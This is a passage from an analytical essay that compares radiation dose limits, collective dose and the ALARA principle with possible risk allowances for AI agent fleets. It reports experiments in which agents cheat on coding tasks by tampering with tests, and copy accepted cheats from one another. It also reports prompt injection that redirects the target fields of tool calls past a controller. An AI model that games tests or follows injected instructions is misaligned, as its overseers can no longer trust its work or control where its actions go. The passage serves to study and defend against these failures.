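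De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that a group can also stay in its new state after the cause has gone. They repeatedly told one of 50 agents what all the others thought about an issue and asked which of two opinions it supported. The probability of choosing the first opinion fitted this curve:

P = ½ × {tanh[β × (m + h)] + 1}

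Here m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity, h is the model's own preference, and tanh is a function with an S-shaped curve. When conformity is strong and the preference is weak, a group can keep an opinion its members would not otherwise choose. On one issue, adding 35 agents that never changed their minds switched the group's opinion, and the group kept the new opinion after those agents left. On another issue, the group returned to its original opinion after the researchers removed 225 such agents.

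These experiments concern words and opinions, so they do not show how often agents shift into harmful behaviour. However, they show that two fleets with the same members and current inputs can behave differently because of what happened earlier. This is a problem for any running total, and starting a new accounting year does not reset either fleet.

### Agents that copy one another

If one agent's failure makes others more likely to fail, harm can grow faster than the fleet. For example, say each agent has a 1% chance of cheating on its own, and each agent that sees another cheat has a 5% chance of copying it. If all the agents see each other's work, and only direct copying counts, a team of 10 produces 0.14 cheats on average and a team of 100 produces 5.8, so ten times as many agents do 40 times the harm. This happens because harm depends on pairs as well as individuals, which is also the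 reason for the squared term in the linear-quadratic radiation curve. If each agent sees only a fixed number of others, direct copying still adds harm, but the total stays roughly proportional to the number of agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such copying, with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

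Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams whose members could read one another's earlier code in a shared record. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record without the sentence.

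In a further experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first bad example caused most of the damage, so a single agent's response to exposure levels off quickly. An operator that limited each agent to one bad example would prevent very little of the damage.

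Catching the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it, since agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

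Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work. When given a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 7 percentage points (39% against 32%).

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no record marked anything as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, an increase of about 40% a round. Warnings from planted honest agents held the share to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

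Copying probably does not explain all of that rise. The planted cheat had only six neighbours, far fewer than 11% of the network, and some agents cheated before any neighbour had. Seeing honest teammates fail may be another reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after they saw six honest teammates fail, compared with none that saw an empty record. But on a second problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

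The experiments are strong evidence that copying can happen, because Vaid changed one feature at a time and fixed the main comparisons in advance. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens in deployed fleets, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, though it is not yet clear how strongly.

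Where agents copy one another, the amount a failure counts against the risk allowance should include the failures it causes. If each failure leads to R more on average, the expected total, including the original, is 1 ÷ (1 − R). That is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the total is limited only by the number of agents left to copy the failure. The operator then gains more from cutting the links between agents than from counting each failure more heavily.

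### A total with a theorem behind it

Privacy research has an allowance for losses that have been mathematically proven to add up. In differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, an organisation adds fresh random noise to each answer it gives about a database. Each answer has a privacy loss, ε. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability can change by at most about 10%.

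When the organisation gives several answers, these factors multiply, so the exponents add:

total privacy loss ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

An organisation with a total allowance of 1 can therefore give ten answers at 0.1 each and must then stop. The bound holds even if someone chooses each question after studying the earlier answers, and whatever else that person knows. Later theorems give tighter bounds for long series. A thousand answers at 0.01 each add up to 10 under the simple rule, but to only about 1.8 if the organisation accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails.

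The proof works because the organisation generates the noise itself and so knows each ε exactly. An AI operator has to estimate the chance that an agent misdirects a payment, and the estimate can become wrong when the model, the agent's surroundings or an attacker's methods change. The sum of expected shortfalls also holds however the losses are linked, but only if every estimate in it is right. The privacy theorem applies directly when a fleet publishes noisy statistics from private records, but it gives no protection when an agent emails a patient's whole file to a stranger, because that message contains no noise.

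## Who holds the allowance, and over what period

Anyone setting an allowance has to choose whose total to keep. Radiation protection keeps separate totals for the exposed person, the workforce and the source of the radiation. An organisation that publishes noisy statistics keeps a single running total of privacy loss for its whole database, although the people in the database bear that loss.

### Three totals for the same radiation

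The dose limit applies to each person, so it caps any one technician's risk but not the number of technicians.

A workforce's collective dose is the sum of its members' individual doses, measured in person-sieverts or person-rem. It can reveal patterns that checking each person's dose against a limit would not. ASN, the French nuclear regulator, reported a collective dose of 33.15 person-sieverts for 278,706 people who worked with radiation outside the nuclear industry in 2020. Workers exposed to natural radiation, such as flight crew, made up 8% of the group and received 68% of the collective dose, though none exceeded 20 mSv. Regulators do not usually set legal limits on collective dose, but plant managers set targets for it, for example during a maintenance shutdown.

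A limit on the source is called a constraint. The US has one for radioactive air emissions from most licensees other than nuclear power plants. Emissions from a site should not give any member of the public more than 10 millirem (0.1 mSv) a year. The licensee calculates the dose to the neighbour likely to receive the most. A licensee that exceeds the constraint has to report the excess and correct its cause.

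The constraint is a tenth of the public dose limit, so ten sites could each expose the same neighbour to the full amount without exceeding the limit. The NRC proposes to raise the constraint from 10 to 25 millirem a year, which would reduce the number of sites to four. It estimates that a person who received the full 25 millirem every year for 70 years would have an extra risk of fatal cancer of about 0.09%, compared with 0.035% under the current constraint. Few sites seem to need the higher figure. The US Environmental Protection Agency studied emissions from 412 facilities and found that most gave nobody more than 1 millirem a year and none exceeded 10.

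### Meeting the limit with more workers

Suppose a repair inside a reactor building involves a collective dose of 50 person-rem. If five people share the work equally, each receives 10 rem, twice the American limit, but if fifty people share it, each receives 1 rem and the employer complies. Under the linear model, the expected harm is 0.025 deaths in both cases because the collective dose is the same.

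In practice the total is likely to rise, because each extra worker also receives some dose on the way in and out. If that adds 0.1 rem per person, the figures are:

| Workers | Dose to each | Within the 5 rem limit? | Collective dose | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.1 rem | No | 50.5 person-rem | 0.025 |
| 50 | 1.1 rem | Yes | 55 person-rem | 0.028 |
| 500 | 0.2 rem | Yes | 100 person-rem | 0.050 |

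With 500 workers, everyone is far below the limit and the expected harm has doubled.

The NRC reports that licensees sometimes spread doses in this way by bringing in extra workers during maintenance to keep individual doses below the limit, which makes the job longer and more expensive. There is a good argument for this up to a point, since most people would think it fairer for fifty people to each face a risk of fatal cancer of about one in 2,000 than for five people to each face a risk of one in 200. The argument is weaker if the employer recruits the extra workers mainly to absorb dose, especially if they have few other jobs to choose from.

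### Contract workers in France

The French nuclear industry relies heavily on contractors, many of whom travel from plant to plant for maintenance shutdowns. Of the industry's nearly 220,000 workers, 160,000 are subcontracted, according to *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer le statut et les conditions* (Cadalen, Laisney and colleagues, 2026), a bill from opposition members of the French parliament. About 30% of them stay at one site and the rest move between sites. During a shutdown, a site may have twice as many contractors as employees of EDF, the company that runs the plants.

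The bill also puts the contractors' share of the yearly dose at 80%. That figure is old. It comes from a study published in 2000 by the sociologist Annie Thébaud-Mony, and a medical director at the French radiation protection office objected in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le suivi sanitaire des nomades du nucleaire se met en place* that the study's data were already out of date. More recent figures from the national dose registry show a similar pattern. According to SFRP (2022), the French radiation protection society, contractors made up about a third of the nuclear workforce, or some 30,000 people, and received more than two thirds of its collective dose. The average contractor therefore received about four times as much as the average member of staff. (The count of 30,000 is much lower than the bill's, probably because it covers only workers with dose records.)

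Cadalen and colleagues argue that subcontracting lets plant operators report excellent collective doses for their own employees. This can happen without anyone exceeding a dose limit. A collective dose target can prevent it only if the target covers everyone who works on the site, including subcontractors' workers.

Nobody knows how much the contractors' health has suffered. The cohort study *Cancer mortality among french nuclear contract workers* covers 9,815 people whose employers monitored their exposure between 1967 and 2000. They had received higher doses than EDF's own staff, but their deaths were 54% of the number expected from national rates, and their cancer deaths were 65%. People have to be fairly healthy to get and keep such jobs, so a comparison with the whole population is weak evidence about the effects of radiation. The median follow-up was only 12.5 years, too short for most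 solid tumours to appear.

Larger studies have sometimes left contractors out. In a 2006 interview with ETUI-REHS, a research institute of the European trade unions, a French union representative pointed out that the French part of the 15-country study of nuclear workers included only employees of EDF and the national atomic research agency. The number of contractors was also uncertain. ETUI-REHS found that France had reported 17,000 outside workers for a European study, while a French report for 2004 counted 31,174.

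### What collective dose is for

Collective dose is useful for comparing two ways of doing the same job, such as the repair with five workers or fifty. ICRP advises against using it to predict deaths from tiny doses, such as those of the 163,633 French medical workers in ASN's figures, who received an average of 0.04 mSv in 2020. According to the NRC, ICRP had already warned in 1977 that the actual risk at low doses might be lower than the linear model implies, and that anyone choosing between practices should therefore use risk estimates with great caution.

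The same warning applies to AI if an operator multiplies a huge number of actions by a failure rate that nobody has measured. A guess of one serious injury per billion answers gives ten injuries for ten billion answers, but that estimate is no more reliable than the guess. The linear model is at least extrapolated from evidence at higher doses.

### Years, averages and unused dose

Cancer risk builds up over a career, so a lifetime allowance would match the harm most closely. The NRC considers a lifetime total impractical to measure and describes its yearly limits as fractions of such a total. A worker who received the full 5 rem every year from 18 to 65 would reach 235 rem. On this reasoning, a worker can safely exceed 5 rem in a year for a short time if the long-term total stays under control.

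The NRC also proposes to delete the limit of 2 millirem in any one hour for areas with unrestricted access. It argues that the yearly limit already gives the same protection, since a person could receive the full 100 millirem at once with minimal effect on safety.

The start and end of the period matter as well as its length. ASN records a French medical worker who received 21.1 mSv between June 2019 and May 2020. The dose exceeded 20 mSv over those twelve months, but not in either calendar year. ICRP's five-year average gives employers more flexibility, because a worker who receives 50 mSv in one year can still receive 12.5 mSv in each of the other four.

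Since 1991, American rules have allowed planned special exposures, in which a worker may, in exceptional circumstances, receive up to twice the yearly limit in one year. The extra dose may not exceed 25 rem over the worker's lifetime, so the employer must first establish the worker's complete dose history. No licensee has reported using this option, and the NRC thinks the paperwork probably deters them.

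Its proposed alternative, the planned occupational dose limit extension, would look back only five years. The employer would start with 25 rem (5 rem for each of the five years) and subtract the worker's dose from the current year and the four before it. The worker could then receive the remainder, as long as the current year's dose did not exceed 10 rem.

Suppose a worker received 1, 4, 5 and 4 rem in the past four years and has received 4 rem so far this year.

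Left from five years: 25 − (1 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 4) = 7 rem

Left under the yearly maximum: 10 − 4 = 6 rem

The smaller figure applies, so the worker may receive another 6 rem. That would bring the year's dose to 10 rem and the five-year total to 24 rem. ICRP's recommendation would allow 10 rem over the same five years.

The five-year cap is also looser than it appears. As drafted, it applies only when an employer authorises an extension, and the extra dose does not reduce the next year's ordinary limit. The same worker could receive another 5 rem the following year, for a five-year total of 28 rem (4 + 5 + 4 + 10 + 5).

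The NRC argues that a worker whose past doses were low has run less risk than the limits allow, so the worker can safely use part of the difference later. The extension could also reduce collective dose. Six workers with enough unused dose could complete the 50 person-rem repair at about 8.4 rem each, for a total of 50.6 person-rem instead of the 55 that fifty workers would receive.

The objection is that leaving part of the dose allowance unused lowers the worker's risk of cancer, and the extension turns that unused part into a reserve for the employer. The employer would have to authorise the extension in writing and explain the risks beforehand, and could not use it for minors or for women who have declared a pregnancy. The draft does not mention the worker's consent.

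Averaging would also make some accidents less visible. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026), a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that an employer would have to report an unplanned breach of the yearly limit only if the worker's five-year total passed 25 rem. If a worker unexpectedly received 9 rem after four years at 1 rem each, the total would be 13 rem and the employer would not have to report the breach. In July, McDermott reported that the NRC expected to finalize its rules in the coming months.

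### Who could hold an AI allowance

A regulator could attach an AI allowance to each instance, each person exposed, each deployer, each model or a whole sector.

An allowance for each instance would not work, although it most resembles a worker's dose limit. A plant that wants 45 more workers has to recruit, train and monitor them, but an operator can start 45 more copies of a model in moments for little more than the cost of computing. Suppose a regulator lets each instance cause $100 of expected losses a year. An operator whose fleet causes $500,000 of expected losses could comply by dividing the work among 5,000 instances, and with 50,000 instances the fleet could cause $5 million. The operator could also shut down any instance that reached its cap and replace it with a new copy that had used none of its allowance.

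The cap would still have a use as a safety cut-off, because it would stop a single agent that repeated the same mistake.

The person exposed to an AI system is the closest counterpart to the radiation worker, and some existing rules protect that person directly. In late 2025 the companion chatbot service Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, as a step towards ending such chats for them. A California law passed the same year requires companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. Only the first rule is a cap, but both measure time, which is a rough substitute for harm because two hours of homework help would use up as much of an allowance as two hours of encouragement to self-harm.

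A daily cap also covers only one service. A teenager who uses three companion chatbots, each with a two-hour cap, can spend six hours a day on them, and no shared record tracks the total as a dose record does for a radiation worker. To keep such a record, companies would have to share information about children's private conversations. Regulators could avoid that by setting each service's cap low enough that the combined use of several remains tolerable, as they do with emissions from sites that release radioactive material.

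A personal allowance has two further weaknesses. It does not protect people who don't use the AI system, such as the supplier who loses a misdirected payment. A fleet can also comply by spreading harm over more people. If nobody may lose more than $10, a fleet that takes $1 from each of a million people stays within the limit.

The deployer is a better main holder because it decides how many agents to run and what they may do, and it has the logs. It can therefore act as a licensee does in radiation protection. The allowance should cover all work done on the deployer's behalf, including by contractors, to prevent the problem shown in the French figures. Otherwise, a bank could hand its riskiest payments to a contractor's agents and lower its own recorded risk while its customers' losses stayed the same. A company should also not be able to multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

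The regulator would also have to decide how much each deployer gets. Equal allowances would be too generous for a corner shop or too strict for a national bank. Allowances in proportion to traffic would fix this but would again limit only the failure rate, so total harm would grow with use. One answer is to fix a total for the sector and then divide it among deployers in proportion to their traffic, so that the allowance per action shrinks as the sector's traffic grows.

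A sector total is the closest equivalent of collective dose. A regulator could use it to see when harm was rising even though every deployer complied. On its own, though, it gives deployers no reason to be careful, and each would have a reason to use as much of the allowance as possible before the others did, so each deployer also needs its own share.

A separate allowance for each model would cover losses from faults that many deployers share. Suppose that 2,000 shops use the same model and each has an allowance of $10,000. One shared fault could cost them $20 million in total without taking any shop over its allowance. Only the developer can correct a fault in the model itself, so it makes sense for the developer to hold the allowance for such faults. The allowance should carry over from one version of the model to the next, or each new release would start again from zero. The developer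 would need reports from deployers, because it often cannot see what happened after an agent acted. No reliable total is possible for a model that anyone can download and run privately.

### An overall cap that one kind of error used up

Even when the right party holds the allowance, a total can hide harm concentrated in one part of a fleet's work. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with tool calls, the structured instructions through which an agent acts. For example, an instruction to send an email has separate fields for the recipient, the text and any attachments. Outside material may properly influence the text, but hidden words on a web page should never change the recipient.

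Rahman and colleagues sorted fields by role into "target" fields, which determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or a payment account, and "content" fields, which hold material such as the text of an email. A detector scored how strongly untrusted material seemed to have influenced each field, and a controller allowed every field that scored below a threshold. They counted an error whenever the controller allowed a field that an attacker had changed.

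On InjecAgent, a collection of test attacks, the controller had an overall error budget of 10%. It stayed within that budget, with errors in 2.9% of fields, but it let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. If a kind of field makes up a share p of all fields and the overall budget is α, the error rate for that kind can be as high as:

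α ÷ p

Target fields made up about 12% of all fields across the models tested, so an overall budget of 1% allows an error rate of about 8% in target fields, and a higher rate when they are rarer.

Rahman and colleagues tried several versions of a single threshold that gave more weight to dangerous fields. Each version either exceeded a 1% budget for target fields on some models or blocked so much that the agent completed almost no tasks on one model. Using a separate threshold and budget for each role kept target errors between 0% and 0.3% on all six models.

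In the main comparison, 6.0% of attacks succeeded with one overall budget and none succeeded with separate budgets, but the separate budgets made the agents less useful. When the controller rejected every suspicious call, agents completed 27.4% of their tasks under the overall budget and 9.9% under separate budgets. The gap was smaller (35.0% against 25.2%) when the controller replaced a suspicious value with a trusted one. These figures come from recorded runs, so they do not show whether an agent could have found another way to finish the task.

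Separate budgets also require enough data. With n examples of a field, the method cannot certify an error rate below 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a 1% budget needs at least 99 examples. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 target fields for each model but at most 22 fields that held passwords or other credentials. They had to combine credentials with other high-risk fields. This brings back a milder version of the original problem, because errors in the rarest fields can again go unnoticed in a larger total.

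A fleet allowance measured in expected harm would have less of this problem than a plain count of errors, since sending a payment to the wrong account would use up more of the allowance than writing a clumsy sentence. But that depends on weighting each kind of error correctly. A regulator could add a separate cap for the few kinds of action that do the most damage, such as payments to new accounts, and leave the rest under the common total.

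### How long an AI allowance should last

A one-year period suits radiation because a worker's dose usually builds up slowly and the harm appears much later. An AI fleet can use up a year's allowance within an hour. Take again the fleet that makes 5 million payments a year, or about 570 an hour, loses $1,000 on each misdirected payment and has an allowance of $500,000. If a faulty update sends every payment to the wrong account, the fleet will use up its allowance after 500 payments, or about 53 minutes.

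Adding a limit over a shorter period, such as a day, would contain the loss. At its permitted error rate of one in 10,000, the fleet makes an average of 1.4 errors a day. If the operator had to stop the fleet at the sixth error in a day, chance alone would halt it about once a year, while the faulty update would cost $6,000 instead of $500,000. This works only if the operator learns of errors as they happen. If suppliers take a week to complain, the operator has to deduct an expected loss from the allowance before each payment and watch for other signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in payments to new accounts.

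Carrying unused allowance forward is reasonable when losses are small and independent. A shop whose agents made few mistakes in the spring could take on more work before Christmas without raising the total for the year. Carryover is a bad idea when failures are linked, because a large reserve allows a large loss all at once. The NRC's draft caps the dose in any one year at twice the usual limit, and an AI rule that allowed carryover would need a similar daily cap.

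## Keeping exposure below the limit: as low as reasonably achievable

A dose limit gives an employer no reason to reduce a dose that is already legal, but under the linear model, reducing legal doses still prevents some cancers. The ALARA rule requires employers to make such reductions when they are reasonable, and most of the argument about the rule is over what counts as reasonable.

### From "practicable" to "reasonable"

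In 1959, ICRP advised keeping doses "as low as practicable". According to the NRC, later advice changed the wording to emphasise reasonable reductions, first to "as low as is reasonably achievable" and then to "optimisation", ICRP's present term. An inspector could take "practicable" to mean anything technically possible. "Reasonably achievable" brings in cost, so an employer need not build a lead wall to prevent a trivial dose. "Optimisation" means the process of choosing a level of protection.

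The principle entered American practice in 1971, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). It involves a good deal of routine work at a nuclear plant. *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) lists examples from the Idaho National Laboratory report: training workers in the principle, tracking trends in individual and collective dose, having a safety committee oversee complex jobs, and designing the layout and equipment to keep doses down.

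### Putting a price on a person-rem

To decide which reductions are reasonable, a planner lists the available measures and estimates how many person-rem each would avert, minus the dose to the people who install it. The planner then adopts measures in order of cost per person-rem averted, starting with the lowest, and stops when the next one costs more than the dose it averts is worth.

This requires a price for a person-rem. The NRC calculates it by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a risk of one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The NRC's result is $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars, or a little over $10 million per death at a risk of 5 in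 10,000 per rem.

Take again the repair with a collective dose of 50 person-rem, and suppose that the planner has four options.

| Measure | Cost | Person-rem averted | Cost per person-rem | Person-rem left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse the job on a mock-up | $20,000 | 10 | $2,000 | 40 |
| Put up temporary lead shielding | $60,000 | 15 | $4,000 | 25 |
| Flush the contaminated pipes | $100,000 | 12 | $8,300 | 13 |
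| Use a remote-controlled robot | $400,000 | 10 | $40,000 | 3 |

The rehearsal and the shielding cost $80,000 and avert 25 person-rem, a reduction worth $130,000. Flushing the pipes would cost another $100,000 and avert 12 more person-rem, a reduction worth only $62,400. The planner therefore stops after the shielding and accepts the remaining 25 person-rem, which correspond to 0.0125 expected deaths.

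The planner has to judge each measure separately. The first three together cost $180,000 and avert 37 person-rem, or about $4,900 per person-rem, so they would pass the test as a package even though the flushing fails it on its own. The planner also has to recalculate after each measure because the dose reductions overlap. A rehearsal that shortens the job by a fifth averts 10 person-rem without shielding, but fewer with it.

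A person-rem counts the same in the calculation whoever receives it, so only the dose limit prevents the employer from concentrating the remaining 25 person-rem on a few people.

At this price, sparing one person 1 millirem justifies spending only $5.20. A regulator could also set a dose below which nobody has to do the calculation. NCRP (2025), a presentation by the American advisory council on radiation protection, cites a yearly dose of 1 millirem that the council has treated as negligible. Under the linear model, that dose adds a risk of about one in 2 million.

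### How far doses fell, and why

The NRC's annual reports on worker exposure show that the collective dose at the average American power reactor fell from nearly 800 person-rem in 1980 to less than 100 by the 2010s. In its proposal, the NRC accepts that the ALARA rule has generally led to low doses.

ALARA was not the only reason doses fell. Doses around 1980 were unusually high because plants were making safety modifications after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators later went longer between refuelling shutdowns, when workers receive much of their dose, and this also let them sell more electricity. Better control of water chemistry is the kind of measure ALARA is meant to encourage, because it left less radioactive material in the pipes, but it also protected the equipment.

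The timing is another reason for doubt, because the average reactor's collective dose had already more than halved by 1990, and until the 1991 revision American rules said only that licensees should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The principle probably helped, since plants built training, planning and dose targets around it, but without a comparable group of American plants that did not use it, the national trend cannot show how much.

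Employers have a financial reason of their own to reduce doses. McDermott reports the NRC's view that work in areas with more radiation takes longer and costs more, because the employer must restrict access and do more surveys. If that incentive is strong, doses may stay low without ALARA. But the incentive applies mainly to work that the employer pays for by the hour, and much less to small releases that reach the neighbours.

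### The case against ALARA

The NRC's main complaint is that ALARA has no clear stopping point. It says the reasonableness test has gradually become an expectation that licensees will use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the reduction. Zhang reports a similar complaint from the American Nuclear Society, which supports ALARA as a way to balance costs and benefits but says that current practice often minimises doses instead.

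The NRC also says the rule is open to selective or inconsistent enforcement. In the repair example, one inspector might accept 25 person-rem and another might ask why the plant had not flushed the pipes. If the plant's managers fear getting the second inspector, they will flush the pipes to be safe. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told McDermott that ALARA had become a "moving target".

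As evidence of excessive spending, the NRC points out that the amounts licensees will pay to avert a person-rem vary widely and are generally well above its own figure. A plant willing to pay $50,000 per person-rem would buy the robot in the example, spending $400,000 to prevent an expected 0.005 deaths, or $80 million per death prevented. The same money could save more lives almost anywhere else.

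However, a company may have good reasons to pay more than the official price, which covers only the cancer risk. A welder who receives less dose on one job can do more work later in the year before reaching the limit, and a cleaner work area shortens the shutdown.

Reducing one risk can also increase another. Kathryn Higley, the president of NCRP, gave McDermott the example of a worker who wears full protective equipment and a respirator to avoid radioactive dust. The equipment slows the worker down and can cause heat stress, which may do more harm than the small dose it prevents. This is a good argument against minimising dose regardless of other risks, but ALARA already allows employers to weigh such trade-offs.

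The projected savings from dropping the rule are modest. The NRC puts them at $9.53 million a year for industry, $704,000 for itself and $244,000 for the states that regulate radioactive materials under agreements with it. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that these savings were "quite small" compared with annual operating costs, and that workers might cancel them out by demanding higher pay if their doses rose. At the dollar value the NRC places on avoiding each person-rem, the total of about $10.5 million is equivalent to about 2,000 person-rem, which corresponds to one expected death. If the change increased the country's collective dose by more than that each year, it would do more harm than good on these figures. The NRC says the change has other benefits it could not quantify, such as faster development of new reactors, and the case for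 the change depends heavily on them.

### The American reversal

The NRC defended ALARA in 2021, when it rejected the petitions against the linear model. It said compliance depended on whether a licensee had taken reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, and did not require the lowest possible dose. The agency says this description is still correct, but it now considers the rule too subjective in practice.

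National policy changed in between. In an executive order of 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA as part of a complete revision of its rules. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the deadlines as nine months for proposed rules and eighteen months for final ones.

The Department of Energy acted first, although the order had not told it to. Its rules cover its own reactors and those that companies build under its pilot programme. According to Zhang, the department began removing ALARA from its regulations as early as autumn 2025, and reportedly showed the changes only to nuclear companies at first. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright cited the Idaho report in a memorandum that removed the principle from all the department's directives and regulations. A department spokesperson said the new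 orders cut redundant paperwork without loosening safety rules.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace ALARA with what it calls a graded approach to dose management, in which specific duties begin at specific doses. It gives these examples for workers:

| Expected dose in a year | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Above 100 millirem (1 mSv) | Train the worker in radiation safety |
| Above 500 millirem (5 mSv) | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
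| Above 5 rem (50 mSv) | Use a special authorisation, such as the proposed dose limit extension |

Apart from the extension, these duties already exist. The more important change is to the rule's purpose. ALARA requires a licensee to reduce doses because lower doses mean less risk, whereas the graded approach requires protective measures to keep doses from exceeding the limit. The NRC says that reducing the public's dose below the limit is not in itself necessary for safety.

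That is hard to reconcile with the linear model, which the NRC has kept, because under that model any reduction in dose lowers the risk. The NRC could argue that the risk is already small, about 0.35% for a lifetime at the full public limit, but that bears on whether a reduction is worth its cost, which is the question ALARA was meant to answer.

The cost test would remain in guidance. A licensee could justify leaving out a protective measure by showing that it costs more than $5,200 per person-rem averted, as long as doses stay within the limits. For public doses, a licensee could skip the analysis if it expected less than 25 millirem a year, and could compare costs and benefits if it expected more. These methods would be acceptable, but a licensee could propose others.

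The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that officials said in March they were on course to meet the order's deadline of 23 November. By 1 September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 17 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

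### Supporters and critics of the proposal

Supporters mostly argue that companies need to know in advance what the regulator will accept. Nieh writes in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that developers of advanced reactors should know which requirements they must meet, and that set thresholds are better than an open-ended expectation of further reductions. Existing plants could keep their current programmes. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told McDermott that plants would keep looking for ways to reduce doses. Some supporters want to go further. The America First Policy Institute's *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) also asks for another look at the linear model.

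Critics reply that the NRC could have clarified the word "reasonable" and kept the duty. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told McDermott that she had expected the NRC to do this, though she was open to being convinced that the graded approach would work as well. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists also wants the NRC to improve ALARA. The NRC considered a clarification and concluded that it would not solve the problem permanently. It may be right that decades of habit would persist despite a new definition. But its guidance already contains a price per person-rem, and it could have used that price to define when ALARA requires no further reductions.

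In a January 2026 letter posted on the NRC's website, the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, a group of state regulators, warned that removing ALARA while reconsidering the linear model could raise routine exposures and lead to more breaches of the limits. In the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), former staff of the Environmental Protection Agency ask the NRC to redo the changes entirely or abandon them.

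Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026), a submission from a group critical of the proposal, estimates that if 100 workers each received 25 rem over five years, the radiation would cause cancer in three of them. This is close to what BEIR VII's estimate of one cancer per 100 people at 10 rem implies for that dose. The rule would permit such doses, but few workers today receive anywhere near that much.

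Higley raised a stronger objection, telling McDermott that the US may need to adopt ICRP's lower limit for workers if it drops ALARA. The NRC had earlier declined to adopt that limit partly because workers' actual doses were already below it. If ALARA helped keep those doses low, the NRC cannot remove ALARA and still use the low doses to justify its higher limit.

Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports the change to graded language but disagrees with some of the numbers. She told Nuclear News that individual monitoring should start at 100 millirem, not 500, and that she was not convinced the proposal removed subjectivity rather than replacing one kind with another. Choosing a threshold is as much a judgement as deciding what is reasonable. The advantage is that the regulator makes this judgement once, in public, instead of leaving it to each inspector.

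### What a reasonable reduction would be for an AI fleet

No AI rule yet requires an operator to keep a fleet's total harm as far below an allowance as is reasonable, but the procedure carries over easily where the harm is money. Take the fleet that makes 5 million payments a year, has an allowance of $500,000 and is expected to use all of it. Suppose that the operator could add these safeguards, in order:

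| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected losses prevented | Cost per dollar prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each account number against the supplier's records | $20,000 | $250,000 | $0.08 |
| Have a second model review unusual payments | $60,000 | $100,000 | $0.60 |
| Have a person approve every changed account | $120,000 | $75,000 | $1.60 |
| Have a person approve every payment | $10 million | $60,000 | $167 |

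If "reasonable" means that a safeguard must prevent at least as much loss as it costs, the operator adopts the first two safeguards. Expected losses fall to $150,000, less than a third of the allowance.

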